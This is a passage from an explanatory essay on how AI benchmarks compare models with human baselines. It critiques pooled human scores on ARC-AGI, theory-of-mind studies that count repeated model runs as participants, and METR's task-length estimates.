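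The judges were also laypeople. Jones and Bergen reply that knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots did not consistently predict accuracy, and conclude that the ability to spot AI is fairly uniform across the population. But their study was poorly suited to finding differences between judges. Suppose judges' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Over four games, luck would add variation with a standard deviation of about 25 points. A trait that correlates at 0.3 with true skill would correlate at about 0.11 with the scores, and a study of 158 judges would detect it less than a third of the time.

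Other evidence suggests that expertise does matter. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting AI in a public online test. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised more of the AI responses than other judges did. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on human responses, but with only 33 experts, the study could have missed a modest tendency among them to call everything AI.

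## ARC-AGI and the claim that humans solve 100% of the tasks

The best-known pooled human score in AI evaluation comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. A pooled score counts a task as solved if anyone in the group solved it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests and reward progress on them, reports that humans can solve 100% of the tasks. In the foundation's own studies, people failed between a quarter and more than half of the time, depending on the test version and the counting method.

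### Two testers and 1,729 online workers

Each task in the first two versions of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, loose shapes might move into the holes that fit them. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result of applying it to a new grid. Grids can have up to 900 cells in ten colours, so a random guess has almost no chance of being right. AI systems get two attempts at each new grid.

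*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all of them. The set has 100 tasks, so one person missed three and the other missed two, with none in common. If their misses were unrelated, there would be no overlap 94% of the time. Pooling their results therefore added only two or three points to the individual scores. But two people are a tiny sample, and a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that they were probably not typical.

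*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk on the puzzles. Each worker got five random tasks from either the 400 public training tasks or the 400 harder public evaluation tasks. About ten people tried each evaluation task, with three attempts each. They solved 64.2% of these tasks on average, but 395 of the 400 (98.8%) had at least one solver.

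Both figures come from the same answers. The formula used to separate skill from luck in Pavão's image test also works for tasks, and it gives the evaluation tasks a standard deviation in true difficulty of about 18 points. If difficulty follows a beta distribution with that standard deviation, one random worker would solve 64% of the tasks. At least one worker would solve 84% in a group of two, 97% in a group of five, and 99.5% in a group of ten, so pooling ten workers' answers is enough to add about 35 points. The result for ten workers is close to what LeGris and colleagues found.

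If only workers who solved every task they tried had counted as successful, a third possible headline would have been that two thirds of people can't solve ARC puzzles. Only 33.8% of the evaluation workers met that standard, and 16.7% solved no tasks. If all workers and tasks had been alike, about 11% of those who tried five tasks would have solved them all, and fewer than 1% would have solved none. Workers must have differed in ability or effort, but including people who quit early exaggerates the difference, because anyone who tries only one task has a score of either 0% or 100%.

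Quitting also affects the average. Of the 946 people in the evaluation part, 242 left incomplete data. The average would have been 55.9% if they had failed all the missing tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

LeGris and colleagues interpret the average as a measure of performance, which depends on pay, time and recruitment. They treat the 98.8% as closer to a measure of competence, or whether people can solve such puzzles at all. The distinction is sound, but the 98.8% describes the workers as a group. No worker tried more than five evaluation tasks, so nobody knows how many could have matched the two private testers' scores of 97% and 98%.

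### Six figures for ARC-AGI-2

For the second version, ARC Prize ran its own study, described in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), which tested 407 people from varied professions in a conference room. Each 90-minute session paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task solved. The researchers kept a candidate task only if at least two people solved one or more of its test pairs within two attempts. A test pair is a new grid with its correct answer. About two thirds of the tasks had one test pair, and most of the others had two.

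The "100%" follows from this rule because the researchers removed every task with fewer than two solvers, so the remaining tasks would show 100% however hard people found the test. The rule is also looser for tasks with two test pairs, since two people could each solve one pair without anyone solving both. Chollet and colleagues add that two testers "completed every task" in the evaluation sets, but the chart they cite shows how many people solved test pairs, so it does not establish whether two people solved each whole task.

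Five other figures describe the same study.

| Figure | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|
| 100% | tasks kept, each with at least two people who solved one or more test pairs |
| 75% | attempts "aggregated by task", probably with every task counting equally |
| 66% | attempts at test pairs, probably only those in the tasks kept |
| 62% | all 13,405 attempts at test pairs, including those in tasks later dropped |
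| 60% | average of the "human panel" in the launch announcement |
| 53% or lower | a forum estimate for the 120 tasks used to rank commercial models |

The 62% figure has the clearest denominator. People made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs, and 8,277 of those attempts succeeded. The 66% figure is higher, most likely because it leaves out tasks that too few people solved.

Averaging by task can raise the figure further. Suppose two people try an easy task and both solve it, while ten try a hard one and three solve it. Five of the 12 attempts succeeded, or 42%, but the average of the two tasks' success rates is 65%. According to the forum post, the 75% may also reflect the easier public training tasks, which dominate it. Chollet and colleagues put the tasks that most people solved easily into that set, so a figure that includes them is weak evidence of how well people do on the evaluation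 tasks on which models compete.

The 60% comes from ARC Prize (2025), whose launch announcement gave the human panel two rows in a table of scores. The "at least 2 humans" row listed 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2, and the "average" row listed 64.2% and 60%. Readers could therefore see both kinds of score, but the two versions are hard to compare because the 64.2% is the three-attempt average from LeGris and colleagues, while all scores allow two attempts according to a note under the table. Their two-attempt average was 60.2%.

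The 98% is harder to trace. The forum post treats it as the better private tester's score. But according to the table's note, the human figures for ARC-AGI-1 come from the public set, where 97.8% of the evaluation tasks were solved by at least one person within two attempts. The label "at least 2 humans" fits neither source.

### The forum estimate

The ARC Prize leaderboard scores models on the semi-private set, 120 unpublished tasks that companies' systems see only during testing. The forum post estimates how an average person would do on this set. A chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper shows about 4.8 solvers per semi-private task, and the launch announcement reported that nine or ten people tried each task. Dividing 4.8 by those two numbers gives an estimate of 53% or 48%.

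The estimate depends heavily on the number of testers. Chollet and colleagues write that between two and ten people tried each task, and their totals give an average of about seven attempts per test pair. If eight people tried the average semi-private task, 4.8 solvers would be 60%, the figure in the launch table. With seven people, it would be 69%. The average tester therefore probably solved between half and two thirds of the semi-private tasks.

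The post also argues that the pay discouraged people from working on difficult tasks. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could earn the most by skipping anything that looked hard. The typical attempt took 2.3 minutes and succeeded 62% of the time, so someone who spent ten minutes on one hard puzzle would give up more than $10 they could have earned on easier ones. The researchers also counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who looked at a puzzle briefly and moved on was recorded as having failed it. People who had to finish a fixed set of tasks would probably have scored higher.

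### How hard tasks pass the two-solver rule

A task that few people can solve may still find two solvers by luck. If a share *p* of the public can solve it and *n* randomly chosen people try, the probability that at least two succeed is

$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The second term is the chance that nobody solves the task, and the third is the chance that exactly one person does.

| Share of people who can solve the task | Passes with 5 testers | Passes with 10 testers | Passes with 20 testers |
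|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 9% | 26% |
| 10% | 8% | 26% | 61% |
| 20% | 26% | 62% | 93% |
| 30% | 47% | 85% | 99% |
| 50% | 81% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With ten testers, a task that only one in ten people can solve has about a one-in-four chance of passing, and a task that one in five can solve passes more than half the time. A task is more likely to pass when more people try it, so a larger human study would allow harder tasks to count toward the same "100%".

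Selection also inflates the average success rates. Suppose exactly 20% of people can solve a task. It passes only if at least two of the ten testers solve it, and in the samples where it passes, an average of 2.8 testers do, so the recorded success rate would average 28%. For a task that 10% of people can solve, it would average 23%. An unbiased rate would require a second group of testers who played no part in choosing the tasks.

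The average of 4.8 solvers suggests that most semi-private tasks had well over the minimum number of solvers. But many of the candidate tasks were hard. According to the forum post's reading of the paper's chart, more than 300 had fewer than two solvers, so some equally hard tasks must have met the minimum.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, which ARC Prize calls environments. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each environment has several levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

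The selection rule became stricter. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each environment, and at least two had to complete every level on their first encounter with it. If fewer did, the developers studied video replays to see where people got stuck, revised the environment and had it tested again.

Revision makes sense for a test that people are supposed to be able to solve, because it removes confusing mechanics. But it also gives a hard environment several chances to pass. If the revisions made no difference, an environment that 10% of people can complete would have a 60% chance of passing within three rounds of testing. Revisions that did help would make the environment easier for people. In both cases, the success of the final panel partly reflects the decision to keep testing until two people succeeded.

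The study recorded 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. The paper gives no overall success rate, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists plays and complete solutions for the 25 public environments. These total 145 solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players who tried r11l completed it, while only two of 14 completed bp35. More than half of the players succeeded in six environments, exactly half in four, and fewer than half in the other 15.

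The technical paper describes the private environments as significantly harder than the public ones for both people and AI, so the success rate on the private environments is probably below 42%.

Counting only complete solutions understates how far people got. In bp35, at least four of the 12 players who failed had reached the ninth and last level. Many people also stopped early. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players could continue for 20 minutes before anyone asked them to finish. As in the previous study, they had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could sometimes earn more by abandoning a hard game.

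The researchers excluded sessions in which people rushed through the environments and often dropped the harder ones, because they thought these people had misunderstood the incentive. But the payment rewarded moving on from hard games to easy ones. They also counted a play as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions, so people who gave up almost immediately don't count as failures. Both decisions are reasonable if the aim is to study people who were trying, but they raise the success rate.

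### A baseline made of finishers

ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency as well as completion. On each level, the scoring compares the number of actions a player used, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one who needs ten times as many scores 1%. The paper's text limits the score for a level to 115%, although its equation applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%. The score for an environment is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the player completed, so efficient play on early levels can't make up for failing the last one. The final score is the average over all environments.

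ARC Prize sets the baseline by ranking the people who completed a level from fewest actions to most and taking the upper median. With four finishers, the baseline is the third-place person's action count. People who never finished have no action count, so the calculation excludes them.

Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 40.

| Players | Actions | Score on the level |
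|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 115% (limited) |
| Second | 30 | 115% (limited) |
| Third | 40 | 100% |
| Fourth | 60 | 44% |
| The other six | did not finish | 0% |

A "human baseline" of 100% on this level describes the performance of the third-best player out of ten. The four people who finished the level averaged about 94%, but the average over all ten is 37%, and the median is zero.

The effect grows in later levels, as fewer people remain. In su15, which has nine levels, only three of 13 players completed level five. Their action counts alone set the baseline for levels five to nine, which carry 78% of the weight. These three were probably better than average at the game, and three people are too few to estimate a median with any precision.

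The public data also limit how high the average tester's score could have been. In ft09, four of the ten players completed all six levels, and the others completed three, two, two, one, none and none. Even if everyone had been perfectly efficient, their average score would have been at most 46%. The same calculation for all 25 public environments gives a maximum of 64%, even under the most generous assumptions about players whose results ARC Prize did not list. The real average must be lower, because many finishers used more actions than the baseline.

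ARC Prize originally set the baseline higher, at the second-best player. It switched to the median because one unlucky early choice could lower a player's score too much against such a tight standard. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not pull down an otherwise excellent run. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores at the time, but the baseline still excluded people who failed to finish.

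### What two solvers can prove

ARC Prize mainly claims that its tasks are solvable, and two solvers per task are good evidence of that. If a task contains an error or has no discoverable rule, two untrained people are unlikely to both give the intended answer. Designers need such a check before they count a failure against an AI system. Using members of the public is a strength, since many benchmarks rely on experts to confirm that their questions are sound.

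A pooled standard also fits the foundation's definition of artificial general intelligence, a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because nobody is good at everything, a system could match the average person and still lack abilities that some humans have, including at tasks that a fifth of people find easy. By this definition, the right comparison for ARC-AGI-2 is with all the tasks that at least one person in the panel could solve.

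The result of this check becomes misleading when it is placed beside a model's score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page accurately states that at least two humans solved every task. According to the forum post, however, the leaderboard shortened this to a "Human Panel" at 100%, which a reader would naturally take as the score of people who sat the same test as the models. No one did so; participants tried 33 test pairs on average, and the post's author knew of no human who had ever scored 100% on the semi-private set. The launch announcement also claimed that ARC-AGI-2 kept "the same relative ease for humans", while Chollet and colleagues describe its tasks as more complex and requiring deliberate thought.

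Pooling results also makes AI systems look much better. In the 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that all the entries together solved 49%. They reasonably conclude that nearly half of the tasks were vulnerable to brute-force search, without claiming that AI scored 49%.

The summary of *ARC-AGI-3* contrasts humans, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with AI systems that scored below 1% in March 2026. The first figure is the share of environments that at least two people completed, and the second is an average of squared efficiency. By the second measure, the average human tester would have scored at most 64% on the public environments, which is still far above the AI systems' scores. Each model's attempt ended once it had used five times the baseline number of actions, so any level it completed would have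 scored about 4% or more. A total below 1% therefore means that the models completed almost no levels beyond the opening ones.

### Which humans the models now beat

Nine months later, that gap had closed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the competition results of 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen's system, Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85%. These systems ran offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an open-source language model and four graphics processors.

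A score of 91% is far above that of the average human tester, which ranges from 53% to 75% depending on how the study counts it. It is below the pooled 100%, but that figure combines the results of hundreds of people who each saw a small part of the test. Nobody has published the score of a person who took a whole evaluation set, so the system can't be compared with the best individual. The two people who tried ARC-AGI-1 scored higher than 91%, though on easier tasks.

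ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next.

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
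| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The standard setup lets ARC Prize compare companies' models on equal terms. But human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter is closer to the conditions of the human study in this respect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did far better when it could retain its reasoning and compress long histories.

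With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra matches or beats the median finisher overall, so it clearly beats the typical tester, who often did not finish. The score cannot show whether it also beats the best human tester, because the cap on each level's score hides how far ahead a player is.

The standard score of 70.3% is below the human baseline, but that baseline reflects only the testers who finished. If the model completed every level with the same efficiency, it used about 19% more actions than the baseline. The average tester could not have scored above 64% on the public environments, and the models were tested on the harder semi-private ones. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 therefore probably outperform the average tester even in the standard setup. Gemini 4 Argon, at 49.8%, could be above or below the average tester.

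The wording of the human comparison also changed as it spread. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels. In a post on X, quoted in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the foundation shortened this to say that the model "surpasses human performance" on 96% of levels. The short version could mean that the model beats every human, which the comparison doesn't show. The longer version is too cautious, because only people who completed a level have an action count. Including those who got stuck would make the median tester easier to beat.

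### Ambiguous tasks or difficult ones?

The forum post gives two possible explanations for the low human average on ARC-AGI-2. Some tasks may have several equally good answers, so people who find a valid rule still miss the intended one. Or the tasks may be difficult, with solutions that depend on having the right idea. The author thought the second was more likely, and that AI systems could therefore approach 100% even if people averaged about half.

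According to the launch announcement, solvers get two attempts partly because some tasks are ambiguous by design. The second attempt removes much of the problem, since a perfect solver who faces two equally good answers can submit both. With three equally good answers, the solver would succeed two thirds of the time, and with four, half the time.

A score of 91.25% therefore limits how many tasks can be ambiguous. If Fields Model missed tasks only because they were ambiguous, and every ambiguous task had three equally good answers, about 26% of the tasks could be ambiguous. With four answers, about 18% could be. In both cases ambiguity would lower a perfect solver's score by less than nine points. The average tester fell about 40 points short of 100%, so most of that shortfall would have to come from difficulty or lack of effort.

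This argument assumes that models and people know equally little about which answer the designers intended, which may not be true. Developers can train a system on the 1,000 public training tasks and on huge numbers of similar ones that they generate. The system may then learn the designers' habits and pick the intended answer where a newcomer sees several. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives a reason to suspect this. It reports that Gemini 3, while solving a task, referred to the right colours for the numbers in the grid, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code. The human testers had only a short tutorial, so ambiguous tasks could have lowered their scores by more than nine points.

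People's wrong answers could help to show whether a task has a second valid solution or is merely hard. With a second valid solution, many of the people who miss the intended answer should draw the same alternative grid, whereas errors on a hard task should differ from person to person. On the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, LeGris and colleagues found that the number of different wrong grids, as a share of all submissions, rose as success fell (a correlation of −0.88). That fits varied errors better than a shared alternative, although part of the correlation is automatic, because a task with more failures has more wrong grids to count.

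## Theory-of-mind tests that compare people with repeated model runs

The ARC-AGI studies combined many people into one score. In psychological tests of language models, researchers often do the reverse, running one model many times and counting each run as a participant. A study of only a few models can therefore report hundreds of AI participants.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Psychologists measure it with short stories. In a false-belief story, a character puts an object in a box and leaves, someone else moves it, and the test-taker must say where the character will look on returning. These tests are easy to give to a chatbot because they are short, written in plain text and already have scoring rules. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes how Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks so that models could not have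 memorised them. GPT-4 performed like a six-year-old child, according to Lin (2025) in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. *Machine Psychology* (2023), which set out how to use such methods on language models, warned that studies could reach spurious conclusions if they didn't check whether small changes to the prompt altered the results.

### Fifteen chats and fifty people

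In the best-known comparison, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave five tests to 250 people, about 50 per test, and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. The tests covered false belief, irony, hints, "strange stories" about lies and misunderstandings, and faux pas, in which a speaker unknowingly says something hurtful. Each test had seven to 16 items, including new ones that the researchers wrote for every test except irony.

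The table shows the typical difference, in percentage points, between a model's score and a person's on the original items. The p-values are adjusted using Holm's correction.

| Test | Original items | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 4 | all near perfect | all near perfect | all near perfect |
| Irony | 12 | 0 (p = 0.040) | −17 (p < 0.001) | −42 (p < 0.001) |
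| Faux pas | 10 | −40 (p < 0.001) | −80 (p < 0.001) | +10 (p = 0.002) |
| Hinting | 10 | 0 (p = 0.040) | 0 (p = 0.626) | −20 (p < 0.001) |
| Strange stories | 8 | +13 (p < 0.001) | −6 (p = 0.110) | −13 (p = 0.005) |

(The paper labels these differences *Z*, but they match whole steps in the scores. For example, 42 points is five of the 12 irony items.)

Strachan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 exceeded human levels on irony, hinting and strange stories, and fell short only on faux pas. On the faux pas questions, GPT-4 had usually answered that the story did not reveal whether the speaker knew about the problem. In a follow-up, they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, and GPT-4 was right every time.

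LLaMA2-70B scored higher than people on the faux pas test, but this advantage did not hold up. The correct answer to the key question was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that gave that answer every time would get a perfect score. In new stories that implied the speaker did know, LLaMA2-70B answered much as it did when the story gave no indication either way. Six new stories exposed this problem, which thousands more runs of the original test would not have done.

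### When nearly everyone gets full marks

A ceiling effect occurs when so many scores are at or near the maximum that a test can't separate good from excellent performance. The false-belief scores were so high that Strachan and colleagues did not test them for significance. On irony and hinting, a typical GPT-4 chat and a typical person had the same score (a difference of zero), which also suggests a ceiling.

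A difference can be significant even when most people match the model. Suppose all 15 chats get perfect scores, as do 33 of 50 people, while the other 17 make at least one mistake. The researchers' rank-based test would give p = 0.010, about the same as the uncorrected value for GPT-4 on irony and hinting. "Better than humans" would then mean that the model avoided mistakes that about a third of people made.

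Many of these tests were designed to detect impairments, so healthy adults tend to find them easy. *Mentalizing impairments across 11 psychiatric conditions*, a review of picture-based tests, defines a ceiling effect as a group average of at least 80% of the maximum score. On four of the tests, 87% to 95% of healthy groups reached that level, compared with 37% to 50% of clinical groups. The hinting task may be less affected, since the *European Psychiatric Association guidance on assessment of cognitive impairment in schizophrenia* reports that it has limited potential for ceiling effects and good sensitivity to differences between patients and healthy people. But a test that separates these groups well can still be too easy for comparing healthy adults with a strong model. According to *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), people scored about 90% on the hinting task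 in the 2024 study, and GPT-4 scored about 100%.

Someone who is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of a perfect score on ten items, and a perfect score is compatible with true accuracy as low as 69%. Repeated runs don't remove this uncertainty. A model could always fail one kind of hint, which makes up a tenth of all hints, and always understand the rest. Its true average would be 90%, the same as people's. But a random set of ten hints would include none of the kind it fails 35% of the time, and every run on that set would be perfect.

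Models sometimes fail on whole types of items. Lin cites a false-belief test on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. Such changes can mislead people too. Strachan and colleagues tested altered stories on 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations.

Newer models have made the ceiling problem worse. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude scored perfectly on false-belief tests, and models were close to perfect on strange stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models match people on such static tests, but that the link between how models represent beliefs and how they plan actions is brittle. Games can test that link, and they leave more room for scores to differ.

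### What 566 GPT-5 participants are

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two games in which players earn more by anticipating an opponent. Its abstract reports 2,099 "LLM agents" and 251 people. The agents are repeated runs of four models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The larger experiment was rock-paper-scissors against three computer programs. The simplest did not account for the other player's thinking, and the others reasoned one or two steps ahead. A win earned one point and a loss cost one. Each of 172 people played 40 rounds against every program, or 120 in all. Each model participant was a single 40-round game against one program. GPT-5 and DeepSeek each had 566 such participants, and DeepSeek had another 568 with a prompt to predict the opponent's move before choosing.

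GPT-5 therefore played about 189 games against each program, compared with 172 for people. The amount of play was similar, even though the study counted more than three times as many GPT-5 participants as people. For a later analysis of strategies, the researchers combined every three GPT-5 games into one participant, which reduced the count from 566 to 188 without changing the data. Their choice of which games to combine made no significant difference. This supports their method, but it also shows that these participants have no lasting individual traits.

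The researchers compared average payoffs with a mixed model:

$$\text{payoff}_{ij} = \mu + \text{group} + \text{opponent} + (\text{group} \times \text{opponent}) + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *u* is how much better or worse participant *i* does than others in the same group, and ε is the remaining variation. The researchers can separate the two for people, who played three games each, but not for GPT-5 participants, which played only one. The formula assumes that *u* varies as much among GPT-5 participants as among people. In the study's other game, the researchers estimated this variation separately for each model, and it was always close to zero.

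GPT-5 earned significantly more than people, by 1.58 standard deviations, and both DeepSeek versions earned significantly less. Against more sophisticated opponents, people did slightly worse, DeepSeek did much worse, and GPT-5 improved. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that conditions were not quite equal, because the models could see the last ten rounds while people had to remember them. People also had only three seconds per move.

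In the other game, the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, and a program plays an employer who chooses whether to inspect. Sixty-seven people played, and each combination of model and prompt had between 49 and 100 runs. Five of the seven combinations earned significantly less than people after a Bonferroni correction. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt did not differ significantly from people.

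In some cases, the runs were nearly identical. With the basic prompt, DeepSeek's 50 runs shirked in 98.6% of rounds. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero for every model except GPT-5.

Standardised effects can become very large when runs barely vary. The prediction prompt raised Gemini's average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, a difference of 5.8 standard deviations, whereas psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. The prompt clearly helped, but the effect is so large partly because the runs differed so little.

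The power analysis also counted runs as participants. It gave a minimum of 13 participants per group to detect a large difference between groups in rock-paper-scissors, and 38 to compare opponents within a group. The study's 566 games exceeded both numbers, but the calculation did not cover how many models or opponents a broader claim would need. Lin recommends planning around the number of independent units and measuring how much a model's answers vary, since they usually vary less than people's.

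### More runs of the same test

The unit of analysis is what a study counts as one independent observation. Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one thing as if they came from separate things. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes an extreme case as "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

People differ in skill, experience and attention, so testing 172 people gives information about how the wider population would do. Running GPT-5 566 times is more like testing one person 566 times and erasing their memory after each game. The runs show how much that individual's results vary, but not how others would do.

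Extra runs also have the same limit as extra people judging the same few images. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that extra runs average out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the differences in difficulty between items.

In an example based on Miller's, a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100% across all possible items. The model and people both have a true average of 50%. The ten items on one test happen to suit the model, so it averages 56% on them. The table compares the model's score with the human average of 50%.

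| Runs | 95% interval, counting runs | p | 95% interval, counting items | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 49% to 63% | 0.09 | 34% to 78% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 53% to 59% | < 0.001 | 35% to 77% | 0.53 |
| 566 | 55% to 57% | < 0.001 | 35% to 77% | 0.53 |

With 566 runs, a researcher who counts each run as a separate observation would be almost certain that the model beats people, although their abilities are equal. The narrow interval supports only the claim that this model, with this prompt and these settings, averages 55% to 57% on these ten items. That could be useful for checking whether an update has changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how the model would do on ten other items, or how another model would do on these.

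### Which findings depend on the correction

Strachan and colleagues compared three models with people on four tests, which makes 12 comparisons. The corrected p-values are consistent with a single Holm correction across all 12. The comparisons that were significant after this correction are the same ones that would have been significant without any correction. But with a Bonferroni correction, GPT-4's results on irony and hinting would have had p-values of about 0.12. Two of the three claims that GPT-4 exceeded people therefore depend on which of these two accepted corrections is used, while the result for strange stories is significant with either.

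The irony and hinting results also depend on the number of chats. In the earlier example with 33 perfect scores among 50 people, running 12 chats, all perfect, instead of 15 would give p = 0.020. That is above Holm's threshold of 0.0125 at that step, so the model would no longer have counted as exceeding people.

In the inspection game, the correction does not change which of the seven comparisons with people are significant. Five have p-values below one in ten million, and the other two have p-values above 0.05 even without it.

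The correction matters more for Sohail and colleagues' test of whether rock-paper-scissors players who adapted better to their opponent also scored higher. They ran six correlations, one for each of three groups on each of two measures of adaptation. Two would have been significant without a correction, with p-values of about 0.034 for DeepSeek and 0.047 for people. None was significant after Holm's correction, yet they still conclude that adaptation "positively corresponds with improved task performance, albeit weakly".

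Among people, these correlations could show that those who are better at reading opponents earn more, but among participants assembled from GPT-5 games, they could show only that some sets of games went better than others.

### The case for counting runs

Strachan and colleagues treated each chat as a "new naive participant" because nothing carries over from earlier chats. This is a good reason to start a new chat each time, since earlier answers in a chat can influence later ones. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that answers from separate chats may be independent draws from one model's possible outputs, but argues that they aren't independent in the way that different people's answers are.

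Runs are a reasonable unit when a claim concerns one model on a fixed task. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers measuring run-to-run variation enough when only a specific set of questions matters, as in a driving test with published questions. Averaging several runs can also reveal smaller differences between models. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that averaging reduces the smallest detectable difference from about eight percentage points to between two and four, if both models answer the same questions.

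The rock-paper-scissors result is also stronger because the programs react to the player, so games diverge and put GPT-5 in new situations. Its lead over people doesn't depend on having 566 games. If GPT-5's result were treated as a single fixed score, the lead would still be roughly 20 times the standard error of the human average, assuming people's scores vary about as much as the study's pooled figure indicates. The evidence that GPT-5 outscores people against these three programs is therefore very strong. The evidence is weaker if the programs are treated as a sample of possible opponents. GPT-5 outscored people against all three, but that would happen one time in eight if each comparison were a coin toss.

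### Counting items or models instead

For claims about an ability in general, researchers can treat each item as one observation. They average the model's runs on each item, average people's answers to the same item, and analyse the differences between the two averages. Miller recommends working with averages for each question, and *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, calls the item level the defensible unit of analysis. On the hinting task, this would leave ten observations from the original items, however many chats the researchers ran.

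Lin recommends another option, a mixed model like the one for the image tests, with terms for sessions and items. For a comparison with people, the mixed model also needs to let the gap between people and the AI vary from item to item, because an item that confuses people may be easy for the AI.

Researchers can also use model runs to test new items instead of repeating the same ones. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with 124 people in a persuasion game. The model played 200 games, with 40 sets of payoffs for each of five scenarios, and the people played the same scenarios with randomised payoffs. Having only five scenarios limits how far the results generalise, but the 200 games cover many more situations than 200 repeats of one game would.

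To support claims about language models in general, a study has to count each model as one observation, and it usually needs many more models than researchers have tested. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal 5% false-positive rate can have a real rate of 8% to 12%. With fewer than five, Lin advises treating results as essentially descriptive. Sohail and colleagues did one analysis at the group level, in which people were one group and each of the seven combinations of model and prompt in the inspection game was another. Groups that changed their choices more often earned more, with a correlation of 0.74, but the 95% interval ran from 0.06 to 0.95. Even that wide interval depends on counting the same model with two prompts as two independent groups.

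## METR's task-length estimates and the people who timed the tasks

A shortage of items also affects one of the best-known charts of AI progress, published by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people take to do tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate. The human baseline is therefore a set of completion times. METR updated its chart in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. For most long tasks, METR has had to estimate the human completion times.

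### From a stopwatch to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in an announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, explaining that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with single steps. Kwa, West and colleagues describe the full method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

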